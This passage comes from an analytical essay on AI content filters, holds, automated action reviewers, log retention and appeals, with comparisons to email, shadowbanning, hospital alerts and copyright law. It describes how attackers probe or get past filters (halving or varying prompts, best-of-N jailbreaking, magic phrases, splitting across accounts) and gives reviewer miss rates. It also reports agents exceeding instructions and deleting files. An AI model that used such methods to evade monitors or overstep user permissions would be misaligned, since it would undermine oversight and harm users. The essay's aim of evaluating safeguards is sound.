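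Ordinary users probe filters too. Mowshowitz quotes one who said Fable would help with his research on how models work inside, as long as he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". Mowshowitz suspects that most such stories are jokes or guesses, but he takes probing seriously and thinks a visible filter needs to stop far more harmless requests than a hidden one.

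He still concludes that Anthropic was wrong to hide the filter, because of the suspicion this causes. In his example, a hidden filter weakens 0.03% of answers but makes people worry about 3% of them, while a visible filter downgrades 0.3%. If doubting an answer is even a tenth as bad for a user as a visible downgrade, the doubts alone do as much harm as all the visible downgrades. The 3% and the tenfold difference between the filters are only illustrations. If hardly anybody had worried, the hidden filter would have done less harm by this measure.

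Secrecy also works worst against Anthropic's main targets. According to Mowshowitz, the company clarified that these were foreign adversaries. The system card had already disclosed the safeguard. A laboratory that trains its own models can give Fable 5 a task with a measurable result, such as making training code run faster, and compare the result with what other models achieve, while a small travel website is much less likely to have the staff to do this.

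The loss of precision may have been smaller than Anthropic feared. By September it listed frontier model development among the categories with the fewest false positives, and it has since added a similar visible filter to Opus 5.5. This evidence is weak, because a category with so little traffic will produce few mistakes in total even if its filter is inaccurate. Anthropic has not published the false positive rates for the hidden and visible versions that would settle the question.

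A delayed notice could preserve some of the advantage. If a developer told customers each month which answers it had weakened, an attacker who repeatedly halved a 64-sentence prompt would need six months to find the sentence that triggered the filter. But the attacker could also send 64 versions at once, each missing a different sentence, and find it from a single notice. Honest customers could redo the affected work and testers could correct their scores, but only weeks later, which would be too late to help the nurse.

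### Lost mail and hidden posts

Email operators have faced the same choice for decades. A receiving mail server can reject a message with an error code during delivery. The sending server then notifies the author that the message didn't arrive, and the author can telephone instead. If the receiving server accepts the message and its filter flags it only afterwards, the server can send back a failure notice or silently discard the message. The technical standard for internet mail, Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2008), calls silent discarding "extremely dangerous" and allows it only when the operator is highly confident that a message is fraudulent or otherwise seriously inappropriate.

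An error code gives spammers the same kind of feedback that a visible fallback gives attackers, but the standard still favors it. Email providers also have a reason for silence that AI developers lack, because spammers often forge the sender's address and a failure notice can go to someone who didn't send the message. An AI developer can send its notice directly to the account that made the request.

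Social media companies have a closer equivalent to silent weakening. They can rank a post lower or hide it from search results without telling its author, which users call shadowbanning. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2021), by Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, examined more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for such limits. Twitter had denied the practice and sometimes attributed individual cases to bugs. The paper found random bugs an unlikely explanation, because the restricted accounts clustered among people who interacted with one another. Finding that pattern took a large statistical study, which still couldn't show why Twitter had restricted any particular account.

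More people seem to suspect they have been shadowbanned than actually have been. *Silenced on Social Media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare, though more common for accounts that behaved like bots and less common for verified ones. Yet in a survey for Nicholas's *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (2022), nearly one in ten American social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them. The two studies cover different platforms and use different measures, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Mowshowitz's worry that a hidden restriction troubles many more people than it affects.

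Explanations may also help people follow the rules. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who were told why moderators had removed a post were less likely to have later posts removed. An AI user who knows which topic set off the filter can likewise leave out an irrelevant detail next time. But an attacker can use the same information to get past the filter, and counting later removals can't distinguish people who learned the rules from people who learned to avoid detection.

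The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to give users reasons when they demote a post. It makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which is close to the case in which the mail standard allows a message to be dropped without telling the sender. Anthropic's hidden safeguard, by contrast, applied to paying customers with known accounts, in a field where many ordinary software companies now work.

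## When does holding a request for a further check work?

Holding a request for a further check works only if the second check is better than the first at distinguishing legitimate users from attackers. A wrongly flagged user has to wait, but she can still get the full answer from the model she asked, which she couldn't if her request were sent to a weaker model.

### Three kinds of hold

In the simplest kind of hold, a second program checks the answer before the user sees it. A service that buffers its answers, as Amazon's does by default, scans every piece of text this way, so every user waits a little. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more selective design for Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the text stops appearing while a separate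 model checks the conversation, and the answer then either continues or ends.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that buffering delays a million answers by half a second each, so users wait about 139 hours in total. If the service instead pauses only the 10,094 flagged answers from the earlier example, for 15 seconds each, the total falls to 42 hours. But only flagged users wait, and 99% of them asked for something harmless. Some wait more than once. When the check was new, OpenAI warned that many risky-looking requests from one account could temporarily trigger it for everything that account sent to Sol or Terra. A toxicologist whose work questions looked risky might then also have to wait for help with a cover letter.

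In the second kind, a person approves an agent's action before it runs. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents records a request for approval instead of carrying out the action, and the developer's software can save the paused job. When someone approves the action, whether a minute or a week later, the job resumes where it stopped.

The third kind is quarantine. A mail system moves a suspicious message out of the inbox and keeps it until the recipient or an administrator releases it. Many systems delete unreleased messages after a few weeks, so messages that nobody reviews are eventually dropped.

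OpenAI does something similar with agents that may be exceeding their instructions. In ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, a monitor can pause the task. OpenAI tells the task's owner to compare the agent's actions with what she wanted, and to leave the task stopped if she can't tell whether it should continue. OpenAI offers API developers no general way to resume the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor reacts, and stopping the task doesn't undo it.

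| Kind of hold | What waits | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second automated check | The answer, or the rest of it | Another program | Only happens if the check breaks down |
| Human approval | An agent's next action | Usually the person who gave it the task | The job waits |
| Quarantine | A message or a whole task | The owner or an administrator | It stays where it is, or the system eventually deletes it |

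Who should decide depends on who would suffer from a mistake. If an agent is about to delete a programmer's files, the programmer would bear the loss and can sensibly give permission. But a filter against misuse can't let the nurse approve the release of her own held answer about oleander, because a poisoner would do the same. It needs a second opinion from somebody other than the user.

The second check can also be wrong, and it adds little against wording that fools both models. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's complete system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones, but these figures don't measure how many harmless answers it stopped. In every round of testing before launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found ways past the cybersecurity safeguards, and these worked on many different tasks. It often needed only hours, although it could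 see the second model's reasoning and real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the bypasses the institute reported, but the institute expects to find more.

### How many reviewers a hold needs

Human reviewers are expensive. In the earlier example, a filter with a 1% false positive rate flags 10,094 requests a day, of which 95 are harmful. If a person spends five minutes on each flagged request, reviewing a day's flags takes about 841 hours, which requires 105 full-time reviewers, or about 147 to cover weekends as well. Even if they catch all 95 harmful requests, they work nearly nine hours for each one they find.

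When a person reviews held requests, the user has to wait for any flags ahead in the queue as well as for their own review. Suppose flags reach a single reviewer at random times and take five minutes each on average, though some take much longer. By a standard formula from queueing theory, the average time to a verdict is about 50 minutes if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and ten minutes if the reviewer is busy 50% of the time. Larger teams with a shared queue are faster, but quick verdicts still require paying for some idle reviewer time, including overnight.

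One solution is to flag fewer requests. At the 0.05% false positive rate that Anthropic reported for its newer classifiers, the same traffic would produce about 595 flags a day, which about six people could read.

Another option is to have a program do most of the second check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a reviewer for its programming agent. A fast first stage allows or blocks each action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, a slower second stage reasons through the same material.

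On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the real ones. If a check on chatbot requests did equally well, it would cut the 10,094 flags to about 555, which is again enough work for about six people. It would also release about 11 of the 95 harmful requests. This is only an illustration, because programming commands are very different from questions about toxins.

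### What happened when hospitals made an alert hard to dismiss

Hospitals have compared warnings with blocks in the care of real patients. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, a soft stop shows a warning she can dismiss, and a hard stop blocks the order. Soft stops are easy to ignore, and Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that too many alerts can lead doctors to override the important ones along with the rest.

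In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania compared two systems for preventing clinicians from prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres to one of the systems. For one group, the computer blocked an order for both drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop". The other group kept the existing system, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene.

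From August 2006 to February 2007, the clinicians' orders set off 342 alerts. In the group that got nearly hard stops, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of 111 of the 194 alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. But four patients in the first group were given a necessary drug too late, two of them the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, but the university's review board ended the trial early. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that denying it to anyone would be unethical.

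At the existing system's rate, about 26 of the 194 orders would have changed. The nearly hard stop changed about 85 more, with one known treatment delay for every 21 of these extra changes. The ten-minute measure doesn't show how many of the extra changes prevented bleeding, so it can't establish whether they were worth the delays. The measure also counted as successes the cases where a doctor gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed. An AI developer would make the same mistake by counting every abandoned request as prevented harm.

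After the trial, the hospitals had a pharmacist call about each such order to decide whether it should change. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. By calling, a pharmacist can learn things about the patient that the computer doesn't have.

Most studies of prescribing alerts have had better results. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those that looked at patients' health also reported a benefit to it. Besides the four delays, the review notes that surgical infections rose after an alert was introduced to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

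### Approving without reading

People who supervise AI agents also see too many warnings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. On its own that proves little, because most of the requests are probably for routine commands that deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they evidently do read some of what it shows them. (They may reject a plan because it is a bad plan, of course, and not because it is dangerous.)

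Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught just six of the commands it missed, so adding human review would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

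Testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start. They refused about 17% early in a session, and fatigue lowered that to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people protecting their own work may do better. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it was explaining why it had made the automated reviewer the default.

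Too many requests also lead people to turn the checks off. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off altogether.

The consequences can be serious. In July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access with neither an automated reviewer nor a sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach.

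### How often automated reviewers are wrong

OpenAI gave Codex an automated reviewer in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 actions inside the company to illustrate how it works. 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Under the old system, a person would have had to answer requests for the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

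The Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. People readily approve dangerous commands, so not all of the remaining 0.9% are false positives. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of the actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions.

After a wrongful denial, an agent usually needs one more attempt, because it receives the reason and can try something else. Long jobs depend on this ability to retry. If Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions at random, about a third of jobs with 100 actions will include at least one wrongful block. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the job if there is no one to ask.

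According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex users can also respond to a denial by approving one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

The share of dangerous actions that a reviewer misses depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's reviewer missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It missed 7% of the artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had strengthened it against some of those attacks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, in which the reviewer missed 81%.

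The main weakness of a further check seems to be ambiguity about what the user has allowed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code hasn't given it permission to overwrite the code's history. An attentive user has an advantage here because she knows what she meant. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

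An automated reviewer can also change for everyone at once. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for the reviewer, and four days later it restored the old ones. Vaughan writes in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that the new reviewer mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for data theft, and he quotes a release note that attributes the fault to a "prompting regression". He gives no error rate, and much of his article concerns Codex's separate cybersecurity filter, so it's unclear how many people the fault affected. A large group of human reviewers is unlikely to start making the same mistake at once, but correcting a mistake they all made would probably take longer than four days.

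### How long a hold can last

Under the earlier cost rule, the longest worthwhile wait depends on how good the reviewer is.

Suppose that each minute of waiting costs the nurse 1, up to the 10 that a drop would cost her, and that a leak still costs 1,000. Her request has the same 0.94% chance of being harmful as the average flag. If the reviewer's own time is free, holding beats delivering the answer at once only for waits shorter than these:

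| Reviewer | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests rejected | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 9.5 minutes |
| As good as Anthropic's automated reviewer | 89% | 0.4% | 8.4 minutes |
| As good as the paid testers | 13.6% | 3% | 1 minute |

The 3% is the share of permission requests that ordinary Claude Code users reject. The error rates come from programming and the costs are invented, so the exact minutes mean little. But holding a request for a careless reviewer is worthwhile only if the wait is very short, and in this example even a perfect reviewer is too slow after ten minutes.

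A second program can reread a conversation within seconds, so its delay rarely matters. A person takes longer but can check facts that rereading can't confirm, for example by calling the nurse's hospital to ask whether the patient exists.

For many requests, a short delay does almost no harm. A student whose essay on plant toxins is due next week can wait until morning, and so can an agent asking to delete an old database. Holding works well in these cases if the first filter's result is uncertain and the reviewer has few enough flags to read each one carefully.

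Holding a request works badly when news is breaking. If a reporter asks for help checking a rumour of a nerve gas attack, an answer the next day is useless to her, even though the service loses nothing by waiting. If a city official needs help wording a warning about a chemical leak, the delay also harms the people who would have read it, so a wrongful block does much more harm than wasting the official's time.

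A service can limit this damage by deciding in advance what happens when a hold takes too long. It could immediately give the nurse general treatment advice and a poison centre's number, then add the rest if the check clears her. It shouldn't release the full answer just because time has run out, since a poisoner can also claim to be in a hurry.

The same problem arises when an agent defends a company's network against an intruder at night. OpenAI advises developers to block sensitive security actions when no reviewer is available, but blocking them here could leave the intruder in the network until morning. The company would have to decide beforehand which actions the agent may take alone, such as disconnecting one infected computer, and which are worth waking someone up for.

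## When is it safe to let flagged content through and act afterwards?

A service can deliver flagged content at once and investigate later, so that nobody has to wait. This is reasonably safe if most of the harm would come after the service has had time to react, and if somebody keeps a record, reads it, and does something that helps.

### Labels that block nothing

Microsoft's Azure cloud service rates content as safe, low, medium or high for each of violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Its filters normally block anything rated medium or high. In the annotate mode mentioned earlier ("Annotate only" in Microsoft's *Configure content filters*), they attach the rating to the answer instead of blocking it. The customer's software can then show a warning, alert staff or do nothing.

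For the four main categories, customers need Microsoft's approval to use this setting, and only those with "managed" status can apply. Microsoft isn't currently granting that status to new customers. All customers can choose labels alone for some other detectors, such as the one for copied code, but Microsoft doesn't offer this option for agents. An agent may already have sent the email or deleted the file by the time anyone reads a label.

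Copied code is one problem that a label can fix. When the detector recognises code from a public GitHub repository, Microsoft returns the address of an example and the name of its licence. The programmer can then credit the source or replace the code before publishing. Blocking the output would withhold working code even though one line of text often fixes the problem.

The label only helps if the customer's software uses it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Microsoft doesn't store prompts or answers for filtering, so a customer who ignores the labels probably can't retrieve them later.

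### Checks that finish after the text appears

Like Amazon's service, Azure normally checks each chunk of an answer before releasing it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an asynchronous mode where the user sees each word as the model writes it and the filters check the text a little later. If they find a violation, the answer stops and the app receives a signal. Microsoft guarantees this signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text and recommends that the app then remove the text from the screen. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude" and the flagged stretch is 991 characters long.

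Suppose a model writes 400 characters a second and a person reads 20. The signal arrives within 2.5 seconds, when the person has read about 50 characters. An app that deletes the text promptly can therefore protect a reader who didn't want to see it, but it can't stop someone who does, because a short script can save every word as it arrives.

Microsoft suggests the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants, and the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries. An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation lists the asynchronous mode as a preview for approved customers, but it is now open to everyone. The time saved is usually small, since Microsoft puts the delay at roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point where a filter checks content. Customers who choose the asynchronous mode may also lose some legal protection,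 because Microsoft's promise to defend them against copyright claims might not cover material that the filter flags late.

### What later action can still prevent

How much a service can repair depends on how much of the harm is still to come when it acts. The table compares five leaks an hour after they happen.

| What got through | What the service can still prevent |
|---|---|
| Spam in a million inboxes | Most of the harm, by moving the unread messages |
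| A harmful public post | Further readers and some of the copying |
| The first steps of an attack that needs 200 requests | The remaining steps, unless the attacker goes elsewhere |
| One complete, dangerous answer | Nothing that the answer alone makes possible |
| A threat to attack somebody tonight | Nothing, unless someone warns the police or the victim |

The earlier example, in which later action undid 90% of the harm from a leak, could describe spam. But if a poisoner read the answer about oleander, later action would undo almost none of the harm.

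AI companies mostly use later action against repeated misuse. On Azure, Microsoft scores each customer's traffic by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and Microsoft staff may read some of the unclear cases. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. Microsoft can suspend customers immediately for severe or recurring abuse.

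A weak classifier can be useful if the service counts flags across each account's requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 200 requests and the classifier flags 5% of them, along with 0.05% of harmless requests. If the service investigates every account that reaches three flags, it will catch 99.8% of these attackers before they finish, on average after about 60 requests. Only about 0.015% of harmless users who send 200 requests will reach three flags. If the service instead dropped each flagged request and did nothing else, it would stop about ten of the attacker's 200 requests, and the attacker could reword those.

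The calculation assumes that flags occur at random. A toxicologist's false positives cluster, so she could reach three flags in an afternoon. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts, so the service has to link them.

### Somebody has to keep the conversations

A service can't find a pattern in requests it has already deleted. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each variation may look unremarkable by itself, so the service has to store them long enough to compare them.

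This was Anthropic's main reason for the 30-day rule it introduced with Fable 5. Storage for that long was already common. OpenAI, for example, keeps API request logs for up to 30 days by default. But many businesses had negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider discards each request after answering it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that Anthropic's rule overrode those agreements, with no way to opt out.

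By default, no Anthropic staff can read the logs. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The exception for flagged data affects people the filter wrongly suspects. If the nurse's hospital used one of these models, her notes about the patient could stay in storage for more than 30 days, and a stranger might read them. So a false positive reduces her patient's privacy even if she gets a full answer at once and nobody acts on the flag.

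Regulated companies objected to the rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes complaints that it made Anthropic's best models difficult to use with sensitive information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives some of the reasons. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own clients and amend their contracts. Some firms also have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and those rules exclude Anthropic's reviewers.

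Both companies responded by trying to separate the search for patterns from access to the text. OpenAI went first, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes its system as a test with early customers. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, where automated systems compare related requests. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a suspected problem.

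About two weeks later, Anthropic announced the customer-controlled storage mentioned earlier. Its automated systems search a rolling window of the stored traffic and send any flags to the customer. The customer can hold the encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial security group spent months on the design, including when a human may look at the data.

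The two systems have different weaknesses. OpenAI can restrict a customer because of a signal without seeing the text behind it. If the signal is wrong, the customer may have to either lose access or show OpenAI confidential material to clear itself. Anthropic leaves human review to the customer, which works well when a thief is using a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to know, but badly when the customer's own managers are misusing the model, because the warning goes to their company. Keeping outside reviewers away may also increase mistakes. Microsoft warns customers who opt out of human review on Azure that its detection may be less accurate.

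In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still described the new system as rolling out in phases. Some customers are exempt from retention until the system is ready. The classifiers that act immediately still cover their traffic, but Anthropic presumably can't search it afterwards for patterns that develop slowly, which is why it introduced retention.

OpenAI can also suspend zero data retention on particular models for a single customer if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It tells the customer in writing beforehand, which protects honest customers from secret monitoring but gives a dishonest one time to stop or move elsewhere.

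### Tumbler Ridge

Police said an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before killing herself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account of hers in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI's monitoring systems had picked up conversations in which the suspect in a Canadian shooting described violent scenarios, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to alert the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had banned the account but had not found the "credible and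 imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral to police. After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed.

Detection worked in this case, since the system flagged the account and people read the flag with about eight months left to act. But OpenAI's response, a ban, dealt with the breach of its rules and not with the danger to other people. The ban took away a tool she may not have needed for the attack. Blocking her messages as she typed them would not have warned anyone either. When the danger is a person's intention and not the information in an answer, the value of a flag depends on what people do after reading it.

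O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for calling the police more flexible several months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. OpenAI can now refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it found that account today. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

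In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the procedure in more detail. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk" to others. This standard is close to the one it applied in 2025, so the main change is in the evidence it accepts.

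British Columbia sued OpenAI in a California federal court on 21 September. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province alleges OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. O'Leary's letter mentions a review but no such recommendation. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province's attorney general also said the company had refused to hand over the chat history. Without the history, the public can't judge whether the reviewers missed clear signs or whether the signs look clear only in hindsight. It's also uncertain whether the police could have prevented the attack.

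### Sending the police to the wrong person

Attackers are rare even among people who write about violence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company reviews 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that five of the owners are planning an attack. Its reviewers refer four of the five to the police, along with the 2% of other owners they wrongly judge to be dangerous. Of the roughly 204 people referred, about 200 will be harmless. Some will be novelists, and some will have described violent thoughts because they wanted help with them.

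Reporting a user to the police is harder to undo than banning their account, which a company can quickly restore. The company can't reverse a police visit, delete a police record or make an employer forget about the visit. For someone in a mental health crisis, the visit itself could be dangerous. And if people come to expect referrals, those with violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to chatbots, so the chatbots can't direct these people to help.

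Referral can still be worthwhile. If preventing one attack justifies 1,000 wrongful referrals, the company should refer all 204 people even if the police stop only one of the four attackers. If it justifies only 100, the company should refer them all only if the police would stop at least two. OpenAI's more flexible criteria will probably produce more referrals, both correct and mistaken, but neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post gives the number of referrals or the share that proved mistaken.

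OpenAI also has milder options. If ChatGPT's systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent. In April it said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI could notify if the user seemed to need support. A friend who gets a mistaken message can call the user and find out that nothing is wrong. But this won't help if the user names nobody, and it could make things worse if the contact is the person the user wants to hurt.

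### A copyright law that keeps uploads online

Germany's 2021 act on the copyright liability of online platforms requires a version of allow-and-flag for some uploads that an automated filter matches to a protected work. Many such uploads are illegal copies, but the law permits quotation, parody and pastiche. A program that recognises a film clip can't reliably tell whether the uploader is making fun of the film. If an upload counts as "presumably permitted", the platform must keep it online, inform the copyright owner, and wait for a complaint.

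To qualify, an upload must normally use less than half of somebody else's work and combine it with other content. It must also be either a minor use or marked by the uploader as legally permitted. A minor use earns little or no money and contains at most 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text, or a picture of up to 125 kilobytes. If the copyright owner complains, the platform must have a human decide within a week. The platform also pays copyright owners for minor uses.

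The exceptions cover cases where a week is too long to wait. A trusted copyright owner can have an upload blocked immediately if a person has checked it and declares that the presumption is wrong and that the upload would seriously damage the work's commercial value. Owners can also exclude a film or live broadcast from the rule until its first showing is over. A football league, for example, can't recover the audience for a live match by winning a complaint a week later. Users who repeatedly mark illegal uploads as permitted lose the right to do so for a time.

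The German act implements a 2019 EU directive that makes platforms liable for what users upload unless, among other things, they make best efforts to keep out works the owners have identified. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike out that requirement, arguing that it forced platforms to use filters and so violated freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court upheld the requirement, but only because the directive also protects lawful uploads. It held that a filter would be incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content and so could block lawful content. Platforms also can't be required to block material if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know it was unlawful.

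The court didn't say what error rate would be adequate, and it didn't rule on the German act. The act offers one way to meet the court's demand, because a program can measure 15 seconds far more easily than it can recognise a parody. The limits are crude, though, because a 14-second clip that isn't a parody can stay up until somebody complains, and a 20-second parody depends on the uploader knowing to mark it.

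An AI company can't apply the court's conclusion directly. The case was about what the law may force platforms to block, not what a company may choose to withhold. It also involved damage that money can usually repair, such as that from a song excerpt staying online for a week. The German exceptions are probably a better guide, since they replace acting afterwards with blocking first when most of the loss would come before anyone could decide a complaint.

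There is little public evidence of how well the German rule has worked. Platforms don't appear to have published how many uploads stayed online because of it, how many complaints followed, or how often the owner won. The act gives researchers a right to request data from platforms about their automated blocking, although platforms can charge for their costs. Even with those figures, the rule's effect would be hard to isolate, because large platforms have licences for much of the music people use, so many matched uploads would have stayed online anyway.

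## Do appeals and exemptions repair wrongful blocks?

In an appeal, a user asks a company to reverse a decision, while an exemption relaxes the filter for an approved user's future requests. Most of the evidence on appeals comes from social media, because EU law requires large platforms to publish figures that AI companies mostly don't publish.

### Three steps under European law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that removes a user's content or suspends her account must tell her which rule it applied, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how she can challenge the decision (Article 17). She then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't leave the decision on her complaint entirely to software (Article 20). She can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator (Article 21). That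 body should normally decide within 90 days, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through online platforms' own systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Nearly all of these disputes are about company rules, as they would be at an AI company. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, and only 1% dealt with content reported as illegal.

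Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' filings for the second half of 2025 and finds that they reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without giving any outcomes.

Very few users take the third step, an outside dispute. They filed about 15,000 in the same six months, or one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. A platform may also stop handling complaints from people who keep filing clearly unfounded ones. Platforms did this 1.65 million times in that period, and YouTube accounted for more than 90% of those cases.

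### What happened when outsiders checked

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about six social platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, which took 65 days on average. Staff could see the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. They overturned 52% of the removals they reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave reported content online.

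In the other 7,378 cases the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. If you include these, 88% of its decisions went against the platform. Maynard reports that users won 85.5% of the time across all outside bodies in the second half of 2025. Most of those wins were probably defaults too, since the Centre handles a large share of all outside disputes.

A default decision does little for the user, because nobody has examined her case and the platform can ignore the result. The Centre rarely learns whether platforms comply. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three anti-hatred and media groups had reported, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

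The problem is worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 such disputes were eligible, but the platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases, and the Centre overturned about a third of those suspensions. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the post that led to the ban. YouTube told Courthouse News that it withheld content because the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement. The dispute over AI companies' stored conversations is similar, because in both cases an outsider can't correct a mistake without seeing the private material behind it.

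Appeals can work when the platform cooperates and the user can wait. A Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025. The picture followed Meta's rules, and Meta put it back in March.

### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

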